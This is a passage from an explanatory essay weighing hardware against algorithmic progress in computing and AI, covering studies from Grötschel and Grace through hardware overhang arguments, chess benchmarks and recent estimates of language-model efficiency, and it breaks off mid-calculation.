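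According to Grötschel, one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, a speedup of 43 million times. He attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms. If the two factors are independent, the 1988 algorithm would have needed about a month on a 2003 computer, and the 2003 algorithm would have needed about 17 hours on a 1988 computer.

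Over those 15 years, the algorithms doubled in speed about once a year and the processors about every 18 months. Ed Lazowska, who had helped to lead the working group behind the report, said such improvements made Moore's law "look trivial", according to UW CSE's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011). That is an exaggeration even for this problem, since processors accounted for ten of the 25 doublings. The problem is also only one example, and the old algorithms handled it extremely badly. The advisers mentioned speech recognition, translation and chess too, but said progress there was hard to quantify because the results had improved in quality as well as speed.

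### Grace's six domains

For *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace looked for more representative evidence. She was a visiting researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. She concluded that algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much to progress as hardware had in many of the areas she examined.

Grace's most careful evidence came from competitions in Boolean satisfiability, in which programs must find true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true, or show that none exist. The organisers used the same processors in 2007 and 2009, so faster hardware cannot explain any improvement. Grace compared the best times on industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in both competitions. The average problem took 25 per cent less time in 2009, or about 13 per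 cent less a year. At that rate, the time halves every five years or so, which is much slower than Moore's law. She noted that her way of averaging tends to understate progress.

Progress looks much faster in a collection of problems that João Marques-Silva, a researcher in the field, chose to illustrate how quickly these programs had improved. One problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.04 seconds four years later, although Grace could not establish what hardware he used. She warned that people tend to notice and report the problems on which progress has been fast. The same warning applies to Grötschel's example. Grace found that programs for a related kind of planning problem, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, had doubled in speed about once a year, but she noted that people had drawn attention to this kind of problem because the programs had improved so much.

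Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. Grace thought hardware caused about half of this gain, though the estimates varied widely. In 2008 a Swedish rating organisation moved its chess programs to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a newer type of operating system. The programs' average rating rose by 120 points, about two and a half years' normal gain. Others have since separated the effects of hardware and software more directly by running modern chess programs on old computers.

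In Go, too, about half the progress seemed to come from hardware. For factoring large numbers, Grace could not separate the effects of hardware and software. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades, but the computing power used to set the records also grew, ten-thousand-fold.

Grace's evidence for software was weakest in machine learning, where gains in accuracy had been shrinking for decades except in some vision tasks. AI Impacts cautions that nobody updated her results after 2013 and that progress in machine learning had sped up by 2017. Researchers later measured the efficiency of neural networks separately.

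### Sherry and Thompson's 113 problems

Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson of MIT (not the Thompson who worked on the theory of chip area) objected that the president's advisers had generalized from one example. To avoid favoring problems that had seen fast progress, their paper *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) used the problems treated as important in 57 textbooks, which were published since the 1960s and covered 11 fields of computing. Sherry and Thompson then searched more than 1,100 research papers for improved methods. This gave them 113 families of algorithms, each made up of the methods that solve one problem.

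They compared how the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the problem, rather than timing programs. If an old method needs n² steps for n items and a new one needs n log n, the old one takes about 100 times as many steps for 1,000 items and about 50,000 times as many for a million. They then calculated the average yearly improvement for each family of algorithms and compared it with a standard measure of processor performance from 1978 to 2017.

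One of their examples is the problem of finding the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest total. The first method, in 1977, needed about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. For a million numbers that is 10<sup>18</sup> steps, or about 32 years on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. By 1982 a method needed only about n steps, which would take the same computer a thousandth of a second for the same list. No method can improve on that growth rate, because any method has to read the whole list. An algorithm may therefore improve enormously in five years and then never again, while hardware improves in many small steps.

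Sherry and Thompson could calculate a rate for 110 of the families. The result depends heavily on the size of the problem.

| Items in the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement a year | Doubling time at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% | 12 years |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 5 years |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 2.8 years |

The median family of algorithms improved faster than hardware only on problems with more than about a trillion items. Just under half of the families hardly improved, even on large problems, but 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year. In these fast-improving families, the first method typically needed a number of steps that grew exponentially with the size of the problem, so it was practical only for tiny problems, and a later method made large ones practical. Faster chips could not have done this, because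 exponential growth soon outstrips any gain in speed.

The very high rates need some care because they are measured from the first method in each family, which often tries every possibility and which nobody would have run on a million items. The calculation also ignores any constant multiplier, so it can overstate the gain from a new method that scales better but does much more work at each step. Sherry and Thompson checked this for the 65 per cent of families where they could reconstruct the full number of steps, and including the multiplier made almost no difference. There are exceptions among the rest, such as some matrix-multiplication methods that look fast on paper but that, as far as the two researchers knew, nobody had put into a working program.

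Their study leaves out most of AI because it covers only methods guaranteed to find the exact answer to a precisely stated problem. Methods for transcribing speech or recognising faces have no such guarantee. They also excluded methods that find good approximate answers, and suggest that researchers may have moved towards those as progress on exact methods slowed. In the 1970s researchers improved 34 per cent of the algorithm families then known, and the share fell in later decades.

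Lanier was right that larger problems can overwhelm faster computers, but he took the algorithm as fixed. Better algorithms help most on larger problems, which people can take on only once they have enough memory and speed. Faster hardware therefore makes better algorithms more valuable, a link that Lanier's argument leaves out.

### Where the claim holds

Hardware improved faster than programmer productivity, if Kurzweil's estimate is roughly right, and faster than the typical exact algorithm on problems of up to a billion items. The claim is wrong for Grötschel's planning problem, for many algorithms on very large problems, and for problems that went from impossible to practical to solve. Neither side offered more than anecdotes about the speed of everyday programs.

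In *The Central Metaphor of Everything?*, Lanier (2001) later suggested a distinction that accounts for much of this pattern. Lanier wrote that Moore's law works for things with simple connections to their surroundings but fails for things with complicated ones. A program for linear programming takes in a list of numbers and returns another, so a mathematician can replace its algorithm without changing anything else. By contrast, the first usable surgical simulator took 18 years and 5,000 patients before people could test it. Dictation software was in between, because its core was statistical but it also had to work with Windows and with each user's voice.

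The three measurement studies cannot settle what AI is missing, because they mainly track problems that people could already state and often already solve. In 1988 there was a correct algorithm for Grötschel's problem, although it would have taken 82 years to run. No program then could have understood a novel in that time, and a field can make its known methods 43,000 times as fast without finding one that could.

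Continuous dictation is closer to AI. Like the Sphinx II recogniser that Moravec cited, the Bakers' program relied on examples instead of hand-written rules. If people can build most of intelligence this way, a six-year doubling time for programmer productivity matters little, but it is a severe limit if each ability needs its own hand-written program. Speech recognition was the first exception Lanier named when he admitted that he was "not being entirely fair" to software.

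## What follows if the hardware is ready before the software, 2008–2020

If Lanier was right that software lags, chips will keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing programs. When researchers find them, the programs will run on machines far more powerful than they need. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg worked out the consequences for a conference talk in October 2010. Shulman was from the group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Sandberg had commented on Moravec's forecast in 1998.

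### The argument from cheap hardware

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined an argument they attributed to Moravec, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Its premises are that computers more powerful than a human brain will become cheap within several decades, and that researchers will then probably develop software with broadly human-level abilities within two decades. It concludes that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

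The day after the talk, Sandberg gave a version of the argument in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) in which cheap hardware arrives by 2040 and the software within 30 years of that. He also included the claim that human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and so improve faster and faster. The two versions differ by ten years on how long the software will take, the number the argument depends on most.

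Sandberg found the hardware premise plausible, and Moravec had expected machines to be cheap enough in the 2020s. Critics such as Lanier, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher David Chalmers usually attacked the software premise. Even Vinge (1993), who predicted superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought that writing the software would involve "lots of false starts and experimentation". He therefore expected hardware substantially more powerful than the brain to come first, and he thought the breakthrough might surprise even the researchers who made it.

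### Whether cheap hardware brings the software

Sandberg reported that better hardware had improved AI only weakly in many fields. It had clearly helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, and it let programs learn from larger datasets, but better software often produced bigger improvements. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but he saw no equally radical improvement in machine intelligence.

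Sandberg suspected that AI research has serial bottlenecks, steps that must be done in sequence. A researcher cannot design the next experiment until she has the results of the last one, and some insights may take just as long to reach however many people are looking. He doubted that 10,000 people could do in one year what 1,000 people could do in ten. If he was right, progress towards the software will be slow and irregular, and cheap hardware will not bring it within any fixed period.

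The extent to which faster computers relieve such a bottleneck depends on what researchers are waiting for. Suppose one round of research takes four months of human work and eight months of computing. Computers ten times as fast would shorten the round from 12 months to 4.8, but no computer could shorten it to less than four. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the people and machines available or the means of dividing work among them and combining the results. It judges that a shortage of people and machines has usually been the more important limit, which makes extra hardware look more useful than Sandberg thought.

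Another weakness of Sandberg's historical evidence is that it is unclear what a billionfold improvement in intelligence would look like. If each tenfold increase in hardware adds a fixed amount of ability, a billionfold increase adds only nine times that amount. The premise is also about what happens once brain-equivalent hardware is cheap, which it was not in 2010. By Moravec's estimate of the brain, $1,000 bought roughly enough computing power in about 2025, so the two decades would end around 2045. The two decades have not yet begun if the brain needs ten times as much computing power, as Carlsmith's estimate allows.

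### Why a late arrival could be sudden

Shulman and Sandberg's main conclusion is that an intelligence explosion can start faster if the software arrives well after the hardware. If the software is ready as soon as anyone can afford a large enough computer, the first human-level program will take up nearly all of that computer. Its owners will have to wait for better hardware before they can run many copies, so the explosion will at first go no faster than Moore's law. If the software comes much later, they can immediately run many copies, or a few much faster ones. Sandberg called this surplus of computing power a "hardware overhang".

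To illustrate the difference, suppose a project can spend $1 billion a year on computing. Running one copy of a human-level program costs the whole budget at first, and the cost then halves every year.

| Year | Annual cost of one copy | Copies if the software is ready in year 0 | Copies if the software is ready in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | $500 million | 2 | 0 |
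| 5 | $31 million | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | $1 million | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The early project needs ten years (year 0 to year 9) to get 1,023 copy-years of work, whereas the late project gets 1,024 in its first year, even though it never has more copies than the early one at any given time. People therefore lose a decade in which they could have watched a few expensive systems and prepared for more. The size of the jump depends on how fast costs fall. If they halve every two and a half years, the rate Epoch AI gives for AI chips, the late project starts with only 16 copies after a ten-year delay.

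Sandberg thought machine intelligence would be dangerous if it arrived suddenly, because societies would be unprepared and the leading developers would have reasons to cut corners on safety. He considered slowing Moore's law, but doubted that anyone would want to. He also suggested working harder on scanning and simulating human brains, hoping that this approach would depend more on hardware and that its findings might bring AI software sooner.

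The early case could be less gentle than he expected. The example assumes a fixed budget, but a working human-level program would attract money, and its owners could buy or rent computers that other people already had. They might also find ways to run each copy with less computation. If they cut it by a factor of 32, they could run 32 copies on the chips that had run one.

Sandberg also thought it hard to argue coherently that human-level machine intelligence would arrive both late and smoothly. Yet software may improve in small steps even when hardware is plentiful. A slightly weaker program would then appear shortly before the first human-level one and run on the same cheap machines, and a still weaker one would appear before that. The arrival would be sudden only if one missing idea separated useless programs from capable ones, or if a small improvement in ability had very large effects.

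The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes the second view. Some people have argued that developers should race ahead so that the smartest AI always needs a large share of the world's computers and no surplus builds up. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* calls this a bad argument because intelligence probably has thresholds. If so, an AI could cross one and become far more capable even though developers had used every chip as soon as it was available.

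### A modern chess program on old computers

Measuring an overhang requires a task on which old and new programs can compete. In August 2020 Hippke published such a measurement for chess, asking how well a modern program would have played on the computers of the 1990s.

Hippke simulated slower computers by limiting the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, could examine. He had it play about 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older programs, which gave an Elo rating for each speed. He then used published speed tests to convert positions into MIPS, and MIPS into the year when a home computer first ran that fast.

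| Computer speed (MIPS) | Rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 140,000 | 3,407 |
| 1,092 | 3,181 |
| 68 | 2,831 |
| 4.3 | 1,910 |

Kasparov's rating was about 2,850 when he lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997. Stockfish 8 reached that level at about 68 MIPS, the speed of an Intel 486 processor that went on sale in 1994. So a home computer could have played as well as the world champion three years before Deep Blue beat him, if Stockfish 8 had existed. Hippke put the overhang at slightly more than ten years at its largest, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

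This undermines Moravec's use of Deep Blue to support his estimate of the brain's computing power. If 68 MIPS is enough, Kasparov's efficiency at chess was about one part in 1.5 million, rather than one thirtieth. The amount of hardware a task seems to need depends heavily on the program.

Hippke thought the year he gave for a given speed could be wrong by up to two years. He also gave the program a gigabyte of memory, which almost no 486 had, but he found that memory made little difference. He told a reader that old processors examine about half as many positions per MIPS as new ones. Correcting for this would move the date about 18 months later, still before Kasparov's defeat. Programs that use neural networks also did worse than Stockfish on slow machines, so an overhang in one method need not appear in another.

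Hippke ran the test in the opposite direction in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). He first tried Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games against the latest Stockfish, so he could not measure how much worse it was. He then compared the Stockfish of 2013 with that of 2021. The old version needed 32 times as much computing power to play equally well, while a good desktop processor had become only eight times as fast. Hippke concluded that better algorithms explained 50 to 70 per cent of the improvement over those eight years. He tested only fast games, with 30 seconds or less for each side.

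### Finding a program and running it

However, Stockfish 8 would have been hard to write in 1994, because its developers test new versions by playing them against old ones, which takes a lot of computing. By Hippke's figures, a good desktop processor of 2021 examines about 71 million positions a second, and a Pentium of 1995 examined about 6,200. Test games that take the new machine one day would have taken the old one about 32 years. Shorter games would have helped, but programmers in 1994 could still have tried only a tiny fraction of the changes, even though their hardware could have run the finished program.

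The main objection to a large overhang is that researchers may find software through experiments that need powerful computers. If so, they will find much of it soon after those computers arrive, and the hardware will not go unused for lack of one idea. By Moravec's account, programs for reading printed text developed this way.

But the hardware used for the experiments may itself become a surplus. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that finding a human-level program takes 1,000 trials, and that each trial uses as much computing power as running one copy for a year. A project that completes the trials in a year must have enough hardware to run 1,000 copies at once, and it can use that hardware to run them when it succeeds. The result resembles Shulman and Sandberg's late case, even though the software came as early as the hardware allowed.

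People now use "overhang" for both situations and for others. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses it in a sense close to Sandberg's, for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when developers finish the software. *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023) finds no agreed definition and suggests that the best one would be how far developers could quickly enlarge their biggest training runs. This second meaning matters for proposals to pause AI development, because if chips improved during a five-year pause, developers could train much larger systems as soon as it ended. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looks for similar cases and finds none. A pause might also slow improvement in chips, since AI developers are now among the main customers for the best ones.

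### Large language models

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large body of text. Training it takes far more computing power than running one copy. devrandom (2024) claimed in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* that if such a model reached human-level performance, the hardware that trained it could run on the order of a million copies at once. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts blog guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics processors and that about eight could run it. The training hardware would then divide into about 1,250 groups of eight, each able to run the model. The two claims are compatible because one group can handle many conversations at once.

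A rough calculation shows where such numbers come from. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training takes about 6 FLOP per token for each of the model's adjustable numbers, and producing text takes about 2, so training on a given amount of text takes about as much computation as producing three times that amount. If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same hardware could produce 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days. That is about 5 million a second, enough for 500,000 copies producing 10 tokens a second each. Real systems run fewer copies, because chips that produce text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If each copy also produces 100 tokens of reasoning for every token it delivers, the same hardware can run only about 5,000 copies at that delivery rate.

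The number of copies that the training hardware can run tends to grow with the size of the model. The same reader noted that a model three times as large takes about nine times as much computation to train, because developers also give it more text, but only three times as much to run. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 24 times as much computation as training GPT-4. If its developer had increased the model and the text equally, each copy would take about five times as much computation to run as a copy of GPT-4, and the training hardware could run about five times as many copies. The computation needed to run Grok 4 may differ from this, since developers do not always increase the two together.

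When language models arrived, there was a large surplus of hardware for running them but not for training them. The argument from cheap hardware leaves out the computation that training requires. The $1,000 graphics card that came within a factor of two of Moravec's target would need about 175 years to train GPT-3 and 12,000 years to train GPT-4 at its peak speed in ordinary arithmetic. Even at the speed its maker gives for the shortest number formats, training GPT-4 would take about 370 years.

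GPT-4 does not show whether a hardware surplus makes machine intelligence arrive suddenly, because its copies could not do most intellectual work as well as people. Thousands of copies of a system that could do AI research would also need computing power for their experiments. Forethought considers this the best objection to the idea that they could keep speeding up without more hardware.

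## How much of deep learning's progress came from hardware, 2012–2026

### The image-recognition result of 2012

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, each of which processes the output of the layer before. Few researchers pursued it until *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky et al., 2012) described a network, now called AlexNet, that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Given five guesses for each test photograph, it missed the correct category 18.9 per cent of the time, considerably less often than earlier systems.

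Many people read AlexNet as a win for hardware because most of its method was decades old. Backpropagation is the standard procedure for working out how to change each of a network's numbers to reduce its mistakes. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, dates it to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. Deep convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns at every position in an image, date from 1982, and LeCun and colleagues trained them with backpropagation in 1989. Hooker blames unsuitable hardware for much of the long wait that followed.

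Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Graphics processors, designed for video games and animation, suit this work far better than ordinary processors, which carry out few operations at once and fetch data through a narrow channel to memory. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. Hooker notes that a year later another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

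The Google experiment also shows that graphics processors were not strictly necessary, but they made such experiments affordable for people without 16,000 cores. This let many more researchers try out their ideas, as Moravec had asked for in 1976.

AlexNet also benefited from better software and a large set of training data. Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote a very efficient program for graphics processors, used artificial neurons that made training faster, and added a new method to stop the network from memorising its training pictures. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. To divide the credit, someone would have to train a 1989 network with the chips and pictures of 2012, then swap the ingredients one at a time. Ilya Sutskever, one of the co-authors, later called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, according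 to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He evidently thought that progress after AlexNet still required research as well as more chips.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the history of AI favours methods that make use of growing computation. He notes that computation gets exponentially cheaper over time, but not by much during a single research project. Researchers therefore treat it as fixed, and the main way left to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. This works for a while and pleases the researcher, but progress then levels off, and a simpler method based on search or learning overtakes it by using far more computation.

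Chess and Go both followed this pattern, about 20 years apart. In speech recognition, statistical methods like the Bakers' beat programs that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In vision, researchers abandoned hand-designed edge detectors for networks that learn their own. Moravec had also claimed that scarce computing power leads researchers to pursue the wrong methods, but Sutton adds that they keep making this mistake when computing power is growing.

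Roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He granted that Sutton had many good examples. His objection, as Bailey (2019) summarises it in *The Wrong Classroom*, was that search and learning succeeded only because people worked out how to design them, so none of the examples shows that computation alone was enough. Sutton's essay partly supports this. It describes modern vision networks as using "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", but convolution is itself human knowledge about pictures, namely that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the other side of the frame.

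KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) lists other critics and complains that Sutton seems to make insights from neuroscience, mathematics and psychology useless for progress in AI. That would be disappointing, but it isn't evidence that he is wrong. His claim was also narrower than many readers remember. He wrote that massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use", and finding the means is software work. His lesson is about which software researchers should look for, and it doesn't establish how much past progress came from hardware.

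### Ideas that suit the chips

Hooker's essay is about the kind of computation available, whereas Sutton was writing about the amount. She says a research idea wins a "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. For example, most AI researchers worked in Lisp or Prolog until the mid-1990s, and these languages, like the Fifth Generation machines, suited programs made of logical rules better than neural networks.

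Hooker thought that deep learning's success was making the lottery worse. A new chip took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and it paid off only if it stayed in use for more than three years. Chip companies therefore designed for networks that already had customers. Capsule networks, one of her examples, were meant to better handle rotated objects and the way parts fit into wholes. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips that specialise in multiplying tables of numbers.

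Hooker admits that it is hard to establish whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her best example is neural networks, which did succeed once suitable chips arrived, but capsule networks may simply be a worse method. In 2020 she also worried that increasing a network's size was bringing smaller gains, since nearly doubling the size of one vision network had raised its accuracy only from 78.8 to 80 per cent. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, developers increased training computation about 1,600-fold, and the models kept improving. That weakens her suggestion that the chips had locked researchers into a method near its limit, although there may still be a better method that nobody could afford to try.

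If Hooker is right, the value of a chip and the value of the algorithms run on it depend on each other. This complicates all the later attempts to measure how much each contributed.

### Holding performance fixed

Researchers usually separate the contributions of hardware and software by measuring algorithmic efficiency, tracking how much computation it takes to reach a chosen level of performance. Chip speed doesn't affect this measure because it counts operations instead of hours. Multiplying the computation a developer uses by the efficiency gain over older methods gives effective compute, the amount of computation those methods would have needed for the same result.

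Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, rebuilt 15 popular image-recognition networks and found that by 2019 the best needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet to match its accuracy. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 16 months. Doubling every two years would have produced an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the share of progress credited to hardware depends on the performance level chosen as the target. If the target is easy, an early network can reach it with moderately more computation, so newer methods look only slightly better. If it is hard, the early network might need an impractical amount, and nearly all the progress seems to come from algorithms. Hernandez and Brown likewise thought their 44-fold figure might greatly understate progress in image recognition,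 because it leaves out the work of first making a new ability possible.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues produced the standard estimate for language models by fitting a statistical formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year. Their formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill objected that this is false and could bias the result badly. If the laboratories with the most computing power also have the best methods, the formula cannot separate the effects of the two. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho himself called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", since the true growth in efficiency might be as much as nine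 times slower.

Other estimates of three or four times a year only weakly confirm the figure, because they don't all measure the same quantity. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of them, with halving times of eight, six and seven and a half months. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Another comes from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware, so it measures efficiency in running models rather than training them. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that estimate also depends on only two benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and a small number of open models over a short period.

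### Leaders and followers

By 2025 two estimates put the gain well above threefold. The first had to get round the problem that a benchmark is useful for only a year or two before the best models score close to 100 per cent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They gave each model m a capability C<sub>m</sub> and each benchmark b a difficulty D<sub>b</sub>, and assumed that

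score = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent and α<sub>b</sub> determines how steeply it rises. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because benchmarks share some models, the scale can compare two models that never took the same test.

They then assumed that capability rises by a fixed amount k each time the natural logarithm of training computation F rises by one:

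C<sub>m</sub> = k ln F + b.

Here b stands for the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Models in a family differ in size but share a training recipe, so b is the same within each family. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six.

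The slope k is the weakest part of this estimate. It comes from three families of four models each, and the newest, LLaMA 3.1, gives 0.12, while the other two give 0.18 and 0.20. A smaller k means that computation helps less, so better software must account for more of the improvement. Using LLaMA 3.1 alone therefore raises the estimated gain from software from four or five times a year to 20. The full range of estimates is 1 to 50 times a year.

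MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports a still faster rate for a different quantity, the least computation that any model so far had used to reach a given score on a composite index. In data from 2023 to 2025, this minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median score level and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average. Allowing for other evidence, MIRI expects it to fall about 20-fold in the coming year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

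MIRI's rate measures catch-up progress, and a laboratory that is catching up can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3 per cent of its training computation. But that 3 per cent excludes the computation used to train BERT, and DistilBERT did not surpass BERT. Followers also benefit from knowing that a result is possible. The rate is therefore useful for judging how soon others can copy an ability, but one cannot simply multiply the leader's computing power by it.

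In the MIRI data, the training computation needed to reach a given score falls twofold a year at one score level and about 30,000-fold at another. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* attributed the high average to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which many people think made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of computation. When the author removed both, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16. The commenter dropped that objection but still thought the method unreliable. Newer models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and many of them use extra computation when they answer, which a count of training computation leaves out. Even so, the commenter's own forecast implied about a 13-fold fall over the next year, and both the commenter and the author thought threefold was too low an estimate for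 catch-up progress.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The changes researchers made do not easily explain a six-fold gain in software efficiency every year. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho compares GPT-2 (2019) with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. His best guess is that software efficiency rises tenfold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3's software about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but the two designs do not look that different.

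In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the missing gains by training small language models with improvements from the previous decade, then removing those improvements one at a time. Most improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made a modern network 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Even with generous allowances for better data and other things they did not test, the total was less than 100-fold, compared with a statistical estimate of 22,000-fold for roughly the same period.

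They found most of the rest by varying the amount of computation. The older design, the LSTM, reads a text one word at a time. The Transformer, which replaced it from 2017, can process all the words of a passage together. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

Suppose two methods do equally well with one unit of computation, but the new one with C units matches the old one with C<sup>1.25</sup>. The new method then reduces the computation needed by a factor of C<sup>0.25</sup>, which is 10 at 10,000 units and 100 at 100 million units. A developer who moves from the smaller budget to the larger one will measure a tenfold rise in efficiency, even though neither method has changed.

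Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to the budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers. Another factor of 3.7 comes from correcting how developers divide extra computation between a larger model and more training text. The early rule favoured larger models too strongly, which wasted little computation at small scale but more at large scale. All the improvements whose benefit does not depend on scale add only a factor of 2.6. The total gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 3,360-fold, and in logarithmic terms the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of it. For a model trained with 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the decade's algorithmic improvements may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of Moore's law would give.

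These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest test model had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped five orders of magnitude short of the compute budgets to which earlier results were extrapolated. A small error in the slope of the LSTM curve would change the total greatly, and LSTMs might scale better if people tuned them for as many years as they have tuned Transformers. The total has also changed between versions of the paper, since *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* quotes 6,930-fold. The factor of 2.6 is the same in both, and over 11 years it is only 9 per cent a year.

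*Algorithmic progress in language models* had considered this possibility and judged it negligible, because adding it to the formula barely improved the fit. The experiments are better evidence on this point because they can vary either the design or the budget while holding the other fixed. In historical data, newer designs and larger budgets arrive together, so a formula can hardly separate their effects.

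The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is the baseline. Many recent Transformers use only part of the network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues find that the efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs rises 63 per cent a year as developers scale them up. The models are always about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the rate of progress by that measure is zero.

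The usual calculation treats capability as algorithmic quality A multiplied by training computation T, and finds A by dividing capability by T. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can credit algorithms with gains that came from more computation. In their extreme alternative, capability equals T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. Raising T to 100 raises capability to 10,000. The usual estimate of A would rise tenfold, from 10 to 100, although A was 100 throughout. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found algorithms that suit large budgets because their budgets were growing, and that with fixed budgets they might have found algorithms that suit small ones.

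### Better data

Some of the gain that people call algorithmic comes from better training data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that the term is misleading when it covers all progress not explained by increased computation. Developers once trained models on whatever text they could collect from the web, but they now filter that text heavily and add text that other models have written for training.

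Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this at small scale. They took a published model recipe and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 15 times as efficient over the six years, or 1.57 times a year, far less than the 44 times expected from multiplying the two gains.

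Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Much of it kept training stable on larger networks and more chips, which made more computation usable without reducing the computation needed at small scale. Careful filtering of training text may also help small models most, because they have less capacity to spare for useless text.

Progress with a fixed amount of training computation also differs between tasks, and a single yearly rate for all of AI hides this. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score developers could reach with a given amount of initial training computation. On four of six benchmarks, the limits estimated from earlier models still held for later ones. In mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising.

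### Software's share

Computation and efficiency multiply, so their shares make sense only on a logarithmic scale, which amounts to counting doublings. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) agrees with Epoch AI's figure of about fivefold a year for the growth of training computation. If efficiency grows by a factor a each year, software's share of the growth in effective compute is

ln(a) / (ln(a) + ln(5)).

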